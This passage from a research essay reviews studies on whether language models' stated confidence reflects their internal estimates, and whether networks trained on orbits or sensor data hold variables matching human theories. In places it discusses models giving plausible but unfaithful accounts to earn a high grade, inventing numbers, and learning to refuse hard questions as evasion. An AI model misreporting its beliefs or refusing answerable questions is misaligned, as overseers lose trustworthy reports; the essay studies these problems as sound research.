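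Models can also give new evidence too much weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested models that proposed experiments in batches and saw the results after each batch. All the models reacted more strongly to the new data than a rational agent would, although the researchers had considered that they might instead cling to what they already knew about the subject.

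Errors can grow as an interaction continues. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' updates in games with those Bayes' rule would give, and found that they matched less closely over long games. This happened both to the beliefs the models stated and to those decoded from their activations, so reading the activations would not have avoided the problem.

Larger models do better on average. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that more capable models updated more consistently with the theorem, and *BayesBench* (2026) found that scale improves the inference of hidden quantities from evidence that arrives over several turns. But *BayesBench* also found that an accurate final answer can hide earlier departures from rational updating. An engineer who decides each morning whether to open a pump needs that morning's probability to be right,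 and a test that scores only the last day would not show whether it was.

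## Do stated probabilities follow the internal estimate?

When researchers edit a model's belief state, they check whether its forecast of the next token changes. But when an engineer asks about a crack, the model replies with a stated probability, which could come from something other than that belief state. A language model might state 0.64 because its activations encode 0.64, because it calculated the number in words, or because people often write similar numbers in similar contexts. Most of the experiments that help separate these explanations concern a simpler quantity, a model's confidence in its own answer to a question whose correct answer is known.

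### Three measures of confidence

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a pump with one alarm is cracked and allows only "yes" or "no". The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The token probability of "no", say 0.69, is one measure of the model's confidence in that answer. A probe on the activations gives a second measure, and asking the model how sure it is gives a third, called verbal confidence.

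Token probabilities work best when the answer is one token long. In free text, a model might put all its probability on a crack but split it evenly between "the casing is cracked" and "there is a crack", so each wording would get only 50%. Researchers can avoid this by sampling many answers and counting how many agree in meaning.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether that count, a probe and verbal confidence are interchangeable in small Qwen2.5 models. The raw scores for verbal confidence and the probe had a rank correlation of only 0.086. When the researchers rescaled the measures separately for each pairing of model and dataset, the correlation rose to 0.83, but mostly because both measures were lower on the harder pairings. The higher correlation is therefore little help in predicting which of two questions from the same dataset the model is more likely to get right.

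Stated confidence also depended heavily on the form of the request. The researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels ranging from certain to no idea, and for a choice between answering and passing. For the last, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass earned nothing. The correlations between the three forms ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Answering earns an average of 3p − 2 points when the probability of being right is p, so a model should answer whenever p is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they stated a confidence of at least 90. They stated 90 or more for 13,121 of 15,000 questions, so the number carried little information.

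Ghosh and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the probe was clearly better than chance at predicting disagreement among sampled answers. For factual questions, a classifier that saw only the words of the question usually did at least as well as the probe at that layer. The early signal may therefore reflect little more than how obscure the question looks.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes a stronger case for probes. On 3,020 answers to forecasting questions, a probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Answers given a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those given 0.75 were right 44% of the time. However, the probe and the stated probabilities were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both. Replacing every 0.93 with 0.70 and every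 0.75 with 0.44 would therefore remove much of the calibration error without a probe.

### How a model produces a confidence rating

A model could work out its confidence when someone asks for it, or it could do so while answering and retrieve the result later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B, a model from their employer, Google DeepMind. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a colon, after which the model output its rating. A transformer's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. If the activations at the line break determine the rating, the model must have computed it before the request appeared.

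The researchers intervened at both places:

- **Steering.** They added the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations. At the line break, this changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. At the colon, it worked best in layers 30 to 35. The token just after the line break had no such effect.
- **Restoring.** They replaced the answer with averaged activations, which sent the rating to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the rating.
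- **Swapping.** They moved line-break activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, and the rating fell. Swaps between two high-confidence questions caused much less change, so the line break carries more than the content of the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also stopped the network from passing information between certain tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking the path from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. So the network seems to retrieve a stored result at the colon instead of examining the answer again. With a longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information had already spread through more than a hundred tokens of instructions. Most ratings stayed the same even with the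 short prompt, so they describe retrieval as the main route but not the only one.

The stored result includes information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers found that the line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

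This is some evidence that stated confidence reflects something inside the network, but the stored result is an assessment of an answer already in the text. The question "How likely is it that the casing is cracked?" comes with no answer to assess, so there may be no stored result to retrieve. If so, the model would have to produce the number another way, which these experiments did not examine.

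### Confidence and the decision to commit

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines activations slightly earlier, at the last token before Gemma 3 27B chooses one of four options. Linear probes on these activations explained up to 39% of the variation in verbal confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence. Calibrated confidence is the token probability, rescaled using other questions with known answers. The two predictions were largely independent. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variation in verbal confidence than calibrated confidence did, and 45 points more of the variation in calibrated confidence than verbal confidence did.

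The researchers conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal representation. But a probe on these activations separated right answers from wrong ones only about as well as calibrated confidence did (AUROC 0.59 versus 0.62). A successful probe also doesn't show that the rating depends on these activations. In their trivia experiments, Kumaran and colleagues could also partly decode verbal confidence at the last token before the answer, but editing the activations there had no effect on the rating.

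Verbal confidence may predict whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, the models saw their answers again and chose whether to commit to them or tell a fictitious user "I don't know". The confidence request did not mention this choice. The table covers four models that answer without extended reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The gap is the AUROC for predicting the choice minus the AUROC for predicting correctness.

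| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, in ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 |
| Verbal confidence, as a number | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 |

A gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence is unfaithful, because a perfectly calibrated model can have one too. Suppose such a model receives two readings from a pump and identifies the more likely state of its casing. Its confidence will be 0.64 after two alarms, 0.90 after one and 0.993 after none. If it commits to an answer only when its confidence is above 0.8, its confidence predicts that decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.84, because even well-founded answers are sometimes wrong. The difference of 0.16 is larger than the median gap for ratings in classes.

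Kumaran addresses this problem by removing the part of verbal confidence that the calibrated token probability can predict. The remainder still predicted the decision to commit, but predicted correctness barely better than chance. In four reasoning models, the remainder also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the activations just after the answer already encoded the decision, before the prompt mentioned it. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction for verbal confidence changed how often it abstained.

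Part of what moves a model's stated confidence has nothing to do with whether its answer is right. Kumaran interprets verbal confidence as a measure of how ready the model is to commit to an answer. The part unrelated to correctness could also be described as an error in judging the answer that affects both the rating and the decision. The choice between these interpretations makes little difference to someone reading the number.

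### What orthogonal directions imply

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of overconfidence in the geometry of the activations. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics, general knowledge and trivia. To measure how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, they sampled 50 answers and calculated the share that were correct. In Qwen, a linear probe predicted this share before the model began to answer, with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

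The two probes pointed in directions nearly at right angles to each other. The cosine of the angle between them was below 0.04, and a right angle has a cosine of 0. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for a faithful report but does not use it.

The angle alone can't establish this. Write h for the list of activations, and u and v for two directions. If u and v are orthogonal, then u·v = 0, and moving h along v leaves the reading u·h unchanged. That is useful to know when editing a network. But whether the two readings rise and fall together across questions depends on

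uᵀΣv,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and this can be large even when u·v is zero.

For example, suppose one activation in the pump controller holds the log odds of a crack, and a later layer copies it, with a little noise, into a second activation that determines the stated probability. Even if the two activations have orthogonal directions, the stated probability follows the internal estimate closely because the first activation causes the second. A stated probability could also depend on exactly the same direction as the estimate and still be badly calibrated, if the last step turned every 0.64 into 0.97.

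Two random directions would also probably be nearly orthogonal. Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and about 95% of random pairs of directions in a space that size have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. Miao and Ungar also fitted the two probes to activations from different prompts, one asking for an answer and the other for a rating, which makes the angle between the probes harder to interpret.

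The method of finding the directions matters too. When they subtracted the average activations for low confidence from those for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26 for the prompt that asked only for a rating. It fell as low as −0.63 for a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. They hypothesize that the effort of solving a hard problem somehow raises the stated confidence.

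Their appendix has better evidence. Using the same activations for both quantities, they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and a probe still explained 96% to 99% as much of the variation in stated confidence as before. The accuracy directions explained at most 5.6% of that variation, a correlation of at most about 0.24. This directly supports the claim that these models' ratings hardly follow the internal estimate of accuracy, at least as far as linear probes can detect.

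Miao and Ungar then steered each model's activations until its average stated confidence on each question was close to the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The corrected numbers came from the probe, which the researchers had fitted to questions with known answers. Steering made the models output these numbers but did not teach them to report their internal estimates.

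*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training in Llama-3-8B mainly improved the late step that turns activations into stated confidence. This would be consistent with the model already having useful information about its accuracy and learning to use more of it.

### Steering a belief and asking the model about it

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines which of two answers is more prominent in a model's activations, whereas the studies above concern how sure a model is of an answer. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B prompts containing a false claim, such as "the capital of France is New York", and let the models reason before answering.

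To measure how strongly the activations represented Paris, the researchers took the activation at one layer and position and inserted it into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They repeated this across layers and positions, and defined the dominance of Paris as the share of these activations for which the continuation mentioned Paris. A more credible source for the false claim made New York more dominant, and the models' answers generally matched the more dominant city.

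The researchers then amplified the model's representation of the answer it had not chosen and checked whether its output moved toward that answer. They counted a success whenever the difference between the model's scores for the two answers moved in the intended direction, however slightly. They report success rates of 66.7% to 85.4%, compared with the 50% expected from random changes. This shows that the representation influences the answer, but not how often amplifying it changes the model's choice.

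In a second experiment, the models had to classify the dominance of an answer as low, medium or high. They saw 30 labeled examples but no explanation of the labels. Their accuracy ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The prompt's wording may have helped them, since it strongly affected dominance. In Gemma, the true answer was clearly ahead when the prompt only mentioned the false answer, but clearly behind when the prompt asserted the false answer.

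To rule out this explanation, the researchers left the text unchanged and inserted an activation that represented the false answer. On factual questions, Gemma then rated the false answer's dominance as high in 47% of its classifications, up from 17%. On ambiguous pronouns, the effect on Gemma was less consistent, and Llama's classifications did not change.

A model's reports can therefore depend on its internal state, though only coarsely. Dominance is also a poor substitute for a probability, because the dominance of two answers need not add up to one, and a concept may be easy to decode even while the model is rejecting it. For example, if a controller had just output "there is no crack", this method could probably still decode "crack" from its activations.

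Asking a model about its state may change what researchers want to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate four states, such as how happy or focused they were, and compared the ratings with probe readings. Among the cases with a clear positive association, a probe read on the response before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the rating, while a probe read after the question explained 13.6%. Asking the question typically moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far.

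These ratings can't be checked against correct answers, and the results may not carry over to probabilities, but they suggest a precaution for the pump. If a probe read after the question agrees with the stated probability of a crack, that agreement may have arisen only as the controller responded to the question. Its earlier alarm forecasts could have relied on a different estimate. Researchers should therefore also read the activations before the question, as Kumaran and colleagues did at the line break.

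### Which internal contents reach the answer

Even when a network represents its uncertainty, the form of the answer may determine whether the user sees any of it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the story rules out the white one. The model should express doubt when asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, but it should be certain if the story also rules out the red box.

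When the story left the matter open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words and in 27% when it could reply "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it wrongly chose 5 in 80% of cases. A user who saw only the ratings would conclude that the model hardly distinguished the two kinds of story, although it usually did so in words.

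The researchers then used transcoders, which break a network's computation into separate features, to find 20 features that made the model express doubt. Suppressing them reduced correct expressions of doubt from 99% to zero. Suppressing the top features for certainty made no difference, so certainty appears to be the default that the doubt features override.

The researchers also amplified the doubt features on stories where the model had been overconfident. This corrected up to 32 of 34 answers given in words, and 30 of 82 when the model could reply "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 numerical ratings. The model had typically given the rating 5 a probability of 0.95, and the added doubt was too weak to change the rating. Asking this model for a number may therefore give a worse account of its uncertainty than letting it write "might". The experiment tested one small model without written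 reasoning, and other studies suggest that larger models and longer reasoning reduce overconfidence.

Some of what a model represents internally may not reach its answer in any format. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues note that their method can detect only beliefs that have a name in ordinary language. It would miss the nameless vibration pattern from the earlier pump example, and asking the model about it in words might miss it too.

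### Comparing reports with a known posterior

The main gap in these studies is that nearly all the questions have an answer key, so researchers compare stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. A model can do well on that comparison by learning what kinds of question it usually gets right. To test how well a model reports its beliefs about a hidden cause, researchers need to know, for each case, the probability that the evidence supports, the one that the network's activations encode and the one that the model states.

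The hidden-object stories come close to testing whether a model's stated probabilities follow its internal estimate. If the three boxes are equally likely, the probability that the pencil is in the blue one is 1/3 at first and 1/2 after the story rules out the white box. But Mazzaccara and colleagues counted every story that left the location open as uncertain, so they did not test whether the model's reports reflected such differences. The study of strategic games discussed earlier compared stated and decoded beliefs with Bayes' rule and found that both drifted away from it over long games. They could drift for different reasons, so this doesn't settle whether stated beliefs follow decoded ones.

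For a fuller test using the pump example, researchers could train a language model on many alarm records and some reports from opened pumps, which would teach it what "cracked" refers to. They would never state the alarm rates or the share of cracked pumps, so the model could not simply apply Bayes' rule to figures in the prompt. They would then give it new records, ask for the probability of a crack, and compare the answer with the exact posterior.

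The model's token probabilities would provide a check that isn't available for questions with an answer key. If the model gives the next alarm a probability f, its forecast implies a crack probability of (f − 0.2)/0.6. Suppose that after two alarms it forecasts the third with probability 0.56 instead of the correct 0.584, which implies a crack probability of 0.60 instead of 0.64. If the model states 0.60, its answer has the same slight error as its forecast. If it states 0.64, its answer is correct but must come from something other than the forecast. Over many records, researchers could measure whether the stated and implied probabilities differ from the posterior in the same cases and by the same amounts.

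Researchers should fit the probe to the probabilities implied by the network's forecasts, because a probe fitted to the exact posterior would be trained to correct the network's mistakes. They could then use the probe to edit the activations before the question appears. If they lower the internal estimate from 0.64 to 0.30, the alarm forecast should fall from 0.584 to 0.38. A matching drop in the stated probability would show that the report depends on the same estimate.

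| Alarm forecast after the edit | Stated probability of a crack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.30 | The forecast and the report use the same estimate |
| 0.38 | 0.64 | The report has another source |
| 0.584 | 0.30 | The edit affected only the report |

Researchers could extend the planted-variable experiment that uses ordinary-looking text in a similar way, by giving the student model words for the hidden states and asking it about them. If its reports followed the internal estimate in such tests, they would be faithful to the network. That would not establish whether the estimate concerns cracks or some other property that helps the network predict alarms.

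## Do a network's hidden variables match those of human theories?

Newton explained the motion of the planets by a force that nobody can see. A network that forecasts this motion accurately might contain a variable for the force, or it might rely on something else that predicts just as well. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint (2020) used this example to ask what such a network could teach people who had never heard of gravity.

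### Planets in a world without Newton

Flint imagines people who have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They record the positions of the planets over a few hundred days and train a network that forecasts them accurately many days ahead. He presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, since they are surely the most compact way to make such forecasts. But nobody can find the laws by inspecting the network's millions of weights.

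The trainers might therefore ask the network to describe in words what moves the planets. They don't know the truth, so they can't check the description against it. They can only reward accurate forecasts together with descriptions that are short and seem plausible. If people in this world believed that crystal spheres carry the planets, a short account of the spheres would score well even if the network didn't use spheres to make its forecasts. Christiano's worry about models that aim for a high grade applies here to a whole theory.

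Flint blames the way developers build such systems. They define a large set of possible networks, choose a way to score them and search for one that scores well. He points out that nobody runs a chopstick factory like this, with one department producing random shapes and another grading them. Search works well when a good solution is easier to recognize than to build, as with a program that tells cats from dogs, but badly when developers can't recognize what they want, and they can't recognize honesty from answers alone. He concludes that people need to see how a system works inside and should consider designing AI systems from parts they understand, as engineers design airplanes and microwaves.

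Christiano replied that search was far outperforming design in AI, though he was hopeful that AI systems might eventually do the designing. Another commenter doubted that a designed system would stay transparent, because once the system had read a book, it would contain ideas that nobody put there. The commenter argued that its designers would then understand how it learns but not what it had learned about the planets.

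A different objection is that the network may never have discovered Newton's laws. One commenter pointed out that ancient people predicted the positions of the stars without them. The objection is about what training produces, and researchers can test it.

### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had one star and up to ten planets, and the network received only their positions at regular intervals. Its forecasts explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems that were not in its training data.

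The researchers then tested whether the network would use Newton's variables when it had to learn something new from a few examples. According to Newton, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to output this force for the planets of our own solar system, using the true values at 1% of the points. Its forces at the other points were poor.

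They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its outputs. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. A control program had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, and copied from the most similar cases it had seen. The same search recovered Newton's law from the control program's outputs in all five samples.

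A small planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so a network can't infer the mass from positions, but it needs the mass to predict the force. This could make the test unfair, so Vafa and colleagues included the true force at two points of every test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance changes, so those two points are enough to determine everything else the force depends on. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the mass ratio can be inferred from the motions, and again got a wrong law.

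In similar tests on the board game Othello, networks that had learned to predict moves were fine-tuned to reconstruct the board. They often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover enough of the board to work out the legal moves. By contrast, the small transformers of Shai and colleagues represented different beliefs separately even when those beliefs gave the same forecast for the next token.

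Reading about gravity may not be enough either. The researchers gave three language models from 2025 the orbits of five planets and the strength of the force at a few points, then asked for the remaining values without mentioning forces. Most of the answers were poor. The trial was small and newer models might do better, but the training text of these models surely included Newton's law many times.

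### Finding the force by other means

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network therefore had to learn from data that neighboring bins are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. A linear probe on the bins' representations recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, which is not accurate enough to calculate distances precisely.

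Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, so that small errors would not build up over a long forecast. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws imply approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only two positions of a planet needs the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass, to predict where it goes next. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The table shows how well linear probes recovered each kind of variable.

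| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given more past positions also forecast better, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise. This counts against Flint's presumption, since the better forecaster was built around Kepler's variables. The researchers obtained Newton's variable by restricting the network to two past positions, which made its forecasts worse. They chose two because they knew that Newton's equations need only two, and people in Flint's world would have had no reason to make that choice. The simulations also used a single star of fixed mass, so they tested how force depends on position but not on mass.

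Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original kind of network already encoded the force and that fine-tuning damaged this encoding. They repeated the orbit experiment, but instead of changing the network's weights, they fitted a linear probe to its activations. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network and 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and of distance from the star. Internò and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass, which let the network take shortcuts. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system better than the one on thousands of simulated systems, for which Vafa and colleagues describe using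 stars of many different masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. In a simulation of exploding stars, where the networks forecast badly, no linear probe recovered the energy with a correlation much above 0.2. A fine-tuned network reached 0.71, but it had learned the energy from the fine-tuning data.

Still, a correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the network forecasts by calculating forces. It corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is lower than the R² of about 0.9 for the force in networks that Liu and colleagues believe were fitting ellipses. The force and the ellipse are so closely related that a probe for either will partly succeed on a network that uses the other. Internò and colleagues recovered a formula from their probe with the correct 1/r² term plus an extra expression that they regard as noise. A more decisive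 test would be to edit the activations to change the force and check whether the planet's next position shifts as Newton's laws require.

All these probes require researchers to know in advance what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) comes closer to discovery. Its model learned from simulated orbits without physical labels, and an analysis of its internal variables found frequencies that fall with orbit size as Kepler's third law predicts (the fitted exponent was −1.4991, and the law gives −1.5). But the researchers compared the variables with a law they already knew, again Kepler's.

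### Two descriptions of the same pumps

A network may fail to match a human theory even when it fits the data perfectly, because the data may fit several theories. Suppose a factory reads the alarm on each of its pumps only twice. In the original description, 10% of pumps are cracked and sound the alarm with probability 0.8, while the rest do so with probability 0.2. In a rival description, half the pumps sound it with probability 0.44 and the other half with probability 0.08. The rival gives two alarms with probability

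0.5 × 0.44² + 0.5 × 0.08² = 0.0968 + 0.0032 = 0.10,

which is exactly what the original gives.

| | Original | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Two alarms in two readings | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One alarm in two readings | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| No alarm in two readings | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Probability that a pump with two alarms is in the high-rate group | 0.64 | 0.968 |
| Three alarms in three readings | 0.0584 | 0.0428 |

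A network trained on these records could use either description and forecast equally well. If people take the high-rate group to be the cracked pumps, a network using one description will report a 64% chance of a crack, and a network using the other will report 97%. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and data from a million more pumps with two readings each would not show which is right.

Many other rivals fit too. Two readings per pump supply only two independent facts, that the alarm sounds on 26% of readings and that 10% of pumps sound it twice. The description has three unknowns: the share s of high-rate pumps and the two alarm rates. For any s between about 5.6% and 67.6%, the rates

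high = 0.26 + 0.18√((1 − s)/s) and low = 0.26 − 0.18√(s/(1 − s))

reproduce the records exactly. Across this range, the probability that a pump with two alarms belongs to the high-rate group runs from 0.56 to 1.

A third reading separates the original from the rival. Among 10,000 pumps, the original implies that about 584 have three alarms, and the rival implies about 428. With three facts and three unknowns, only one division into two groups fits, but somebody had to assume that there are two groups. Three groups have five unknowns, and determining them takes five readings per pump.

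### Assumptions and experiments that single out one description

Statisticians call a model identifiable if, under stated assumptions, only one version of it fits the data. Hidden causes that vary continuously are often harder to identify than groups of pumps, and more readings may not help.

Suppose bearing wear w and casing strain s vary independently, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two mixtures,

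u = (w + s)/√2 and v = (w − s)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and have the same normal distributions as w and s. Any sensor reading that depends on w and s can be written in terms of u and v, so a network that represents u and v will fit every possible sensor record as well as one that represents wear and strain. An engineer might ask about wear, but this network has no separate variable for it.

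In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this for disentanglement, the attempt to make a network represent each independent cause of its data separately. They showed that without assumptions about the data and the model, infinitely many ways of mixing the causes always fit the data equally well. The proof extends the example above to independent causes that are not normally distributed, by stretching each until it is normal, mixing them as before and then undoing the stretching.

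Assumptions can rule out the mixtures. Suppose wear and strain are each equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and engineers know that the sensors record weighted sums of them. A plot of wear against strain fills a square, while a plot of u against v fills a diamond. An extreme value of u then forces v close to zero, so u and v are not independent. Wear and strain are the only independent pair, apart from changes of order, sign and scale. This result depends on the weighted sums. If the sensors could respond in any way at all, the stretching trick would allow the mixtures again.

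Experiments can also give people a reason to choose one description over another. Suppose a mechanic fits a new bearing and nothing else about the machine changes. In one description, w changes and s does not. In the other, both u and v change. Someone who assumes that the repair affected only one cause will prefer the first description. To test the rival descriptions of the pumps, engineers could deliberately crack some intact casings. If artificial cracks behave like natural ones, the alarm would then go off on 80% of readings according to the original description and 44% according to the rival.

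A few labels also help, because a probe fitted to some bearings whose wear people had measured would recover wear from the mixtures as (u + v)/√2. The network already contained this information, but nothing in the sensor records identified that combination as wear.

### Agents that succeed under many changes

The theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024), which Friedl and colleagues rely on, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It implies that an agent needs a nearly accurate causal model to succeed under enough changes to its environment.

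The proof recovers the agent's model from its choices. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a pump's casing is cracked, and the pump has just sounded two alarms, after which the probability of a crack is 0.64. The agent also learns that, with probability q, a mechanic has replaced the casing with a sound one since the last reading, which lowers the probability of a crack to 0.64(1 − q). The best guess is "cracked" as long as this exceeds one half, and it changes to "intact" at q = 0.22. Someone who varies q and sees the agent's guess change there can calculate the original 0.64.

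An agent that used the rival description would not change its guess until q reached 0.48. Just before that point, it would be right only 33% of the time, while answering "intact" would be right 67% of the time. Changing at 0.25 would imply a probability of 0.67, and an agent that did so would never lose more than 0.04 points per guess. An agent therefore needs a probability close to the true one to do well at every value of q.

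This is consistent with the result about rival pumps. The theorem describes what an agent must have learned if it succeeds under all these changes, but it doesn't guarantee that training on a given set of records will produce such an agent. Training on records of two readings could do so only by luck, because nothing in the records favors 0.64 over 0.968. To train an agent that succeeds at every q, someone would have to open casings and reward correct guesses, and that kind of information also makes the hidden cause identifiable.

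The theorem is also limited because it takes the agent's goal as given and fixed, as Friedl and colleagues point out. It covers only the parts of the world that affect the reward, and it describes them with variables that the experimenter chose. An agent whose internal variables were mixtures like u and v could still pass every test by making the right choices.

The orbit networks were never tested on changes wide enough for the theorem to apply. The test systems were new, but every planet still moved in an ellipse. If a second star passed through, the planets would stop moving in ellipses, and a forecaster would need to represent something closer to a force. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism will generalize to situations that unfamiliar.

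Success at one task can also leave an agent's model of the world quite inaccurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three kinds of agent on simple simulated machines such as a cart that balances a pole. Each agent turns its observations into internal variables and predicts how these will change after an action. The researchers call such a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states of the machine must get different internal values, and predictions must agree with what happens:

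f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

Here, s is the true state, a is the action, f gives the next true state, r converts a state into internal variables, and f̂ is the agent's own prediction rule. Predicting from the internal variables must give the same result as letting the machine change state and then converting the new state.

None of the agents met this standard. Two of the three kinds earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. Agents that saw only images had particular trouble with velocity, which a single image can't show. Their forecasts for the cart and pole diverged from the true path within 0.6 seconds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the part of the agent that chooses actions may compensate for the poor predictions.

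Even a faithful model might not share any variables with human theories. A network that represented u and v could satisfy both conditions perfectly, because each pair of values for wear and strain gives a different pair for u and v. The definition guarantees that the network's variables can be translated into the human ones, but it doesn't provide the translation.

### Questions with no internal counterpart

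Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside but ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model".

Suppose a network sorts pumps only by how readily they set off an alarm. Some high-rate pumps have cracked casings and others have loose brackets, but the network doesn't distinguish them. After one pump sets off two alarms, the network assigns a probability of 0.64 that it belongs to the high-rate group. An engineer asks whether this pump's casing is cracked.

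The model could translate its estimate into the engineer's terms and add the uncertainty that translation brings. If engineers have opened some pumps and found cracks in 75% of the high-rate group and 2% of the low-rate group, the answer is

0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.02 = 0.49.

The engineer can act on this number, and anyone who opens the pump can score it against what they find. But it doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. Further alarms could bring the network close to certainty that the pump belongs to the high-rate group, yet the probability of a crack would never rise above 0.75. An engineer who didn't know this might wait for more readings, even though they can't establish whether the pump is cracked.

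Translation also depends on having opened enough pumps. If the share of cracks in the high-rate group could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, the answer could range from 0.20 to 0.62. Some questions have no good translation. People who ask which crystal sphere carries Mars would get probabilities for various spheres, which would strengthen their mistaken belief in spheres.

The model could instead reply that the question doesn't fit its variables. For the crystal spheres, this is clearly the better answer. It also avoids a training problem, since a model rewarded for always giving a number will learn to invent one when its variables don't support an answer.

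However, a missing variable doesn't always mean a missing answer. A network that forecasts planets by fitting ellipses may have no variable for the Sun's pull, but the pull follows from variables it does have. If an orbit has a longest diameter of 2a and the planet takes time T to go around it, the acceleration toward the Sun at distance r is

4π²a³ / (T²r²).

A model that replied "this question doesn't fit" would withhold something it could calculate. Few human concepts are likely to match a single variable in a large network, so a model that applied this rule strictly would refuse most questions. Graders would also find it hard to tell a justified refusal from an evasion. If they accepted refusals too readily, the model would learn in training to refuse difficult questions.

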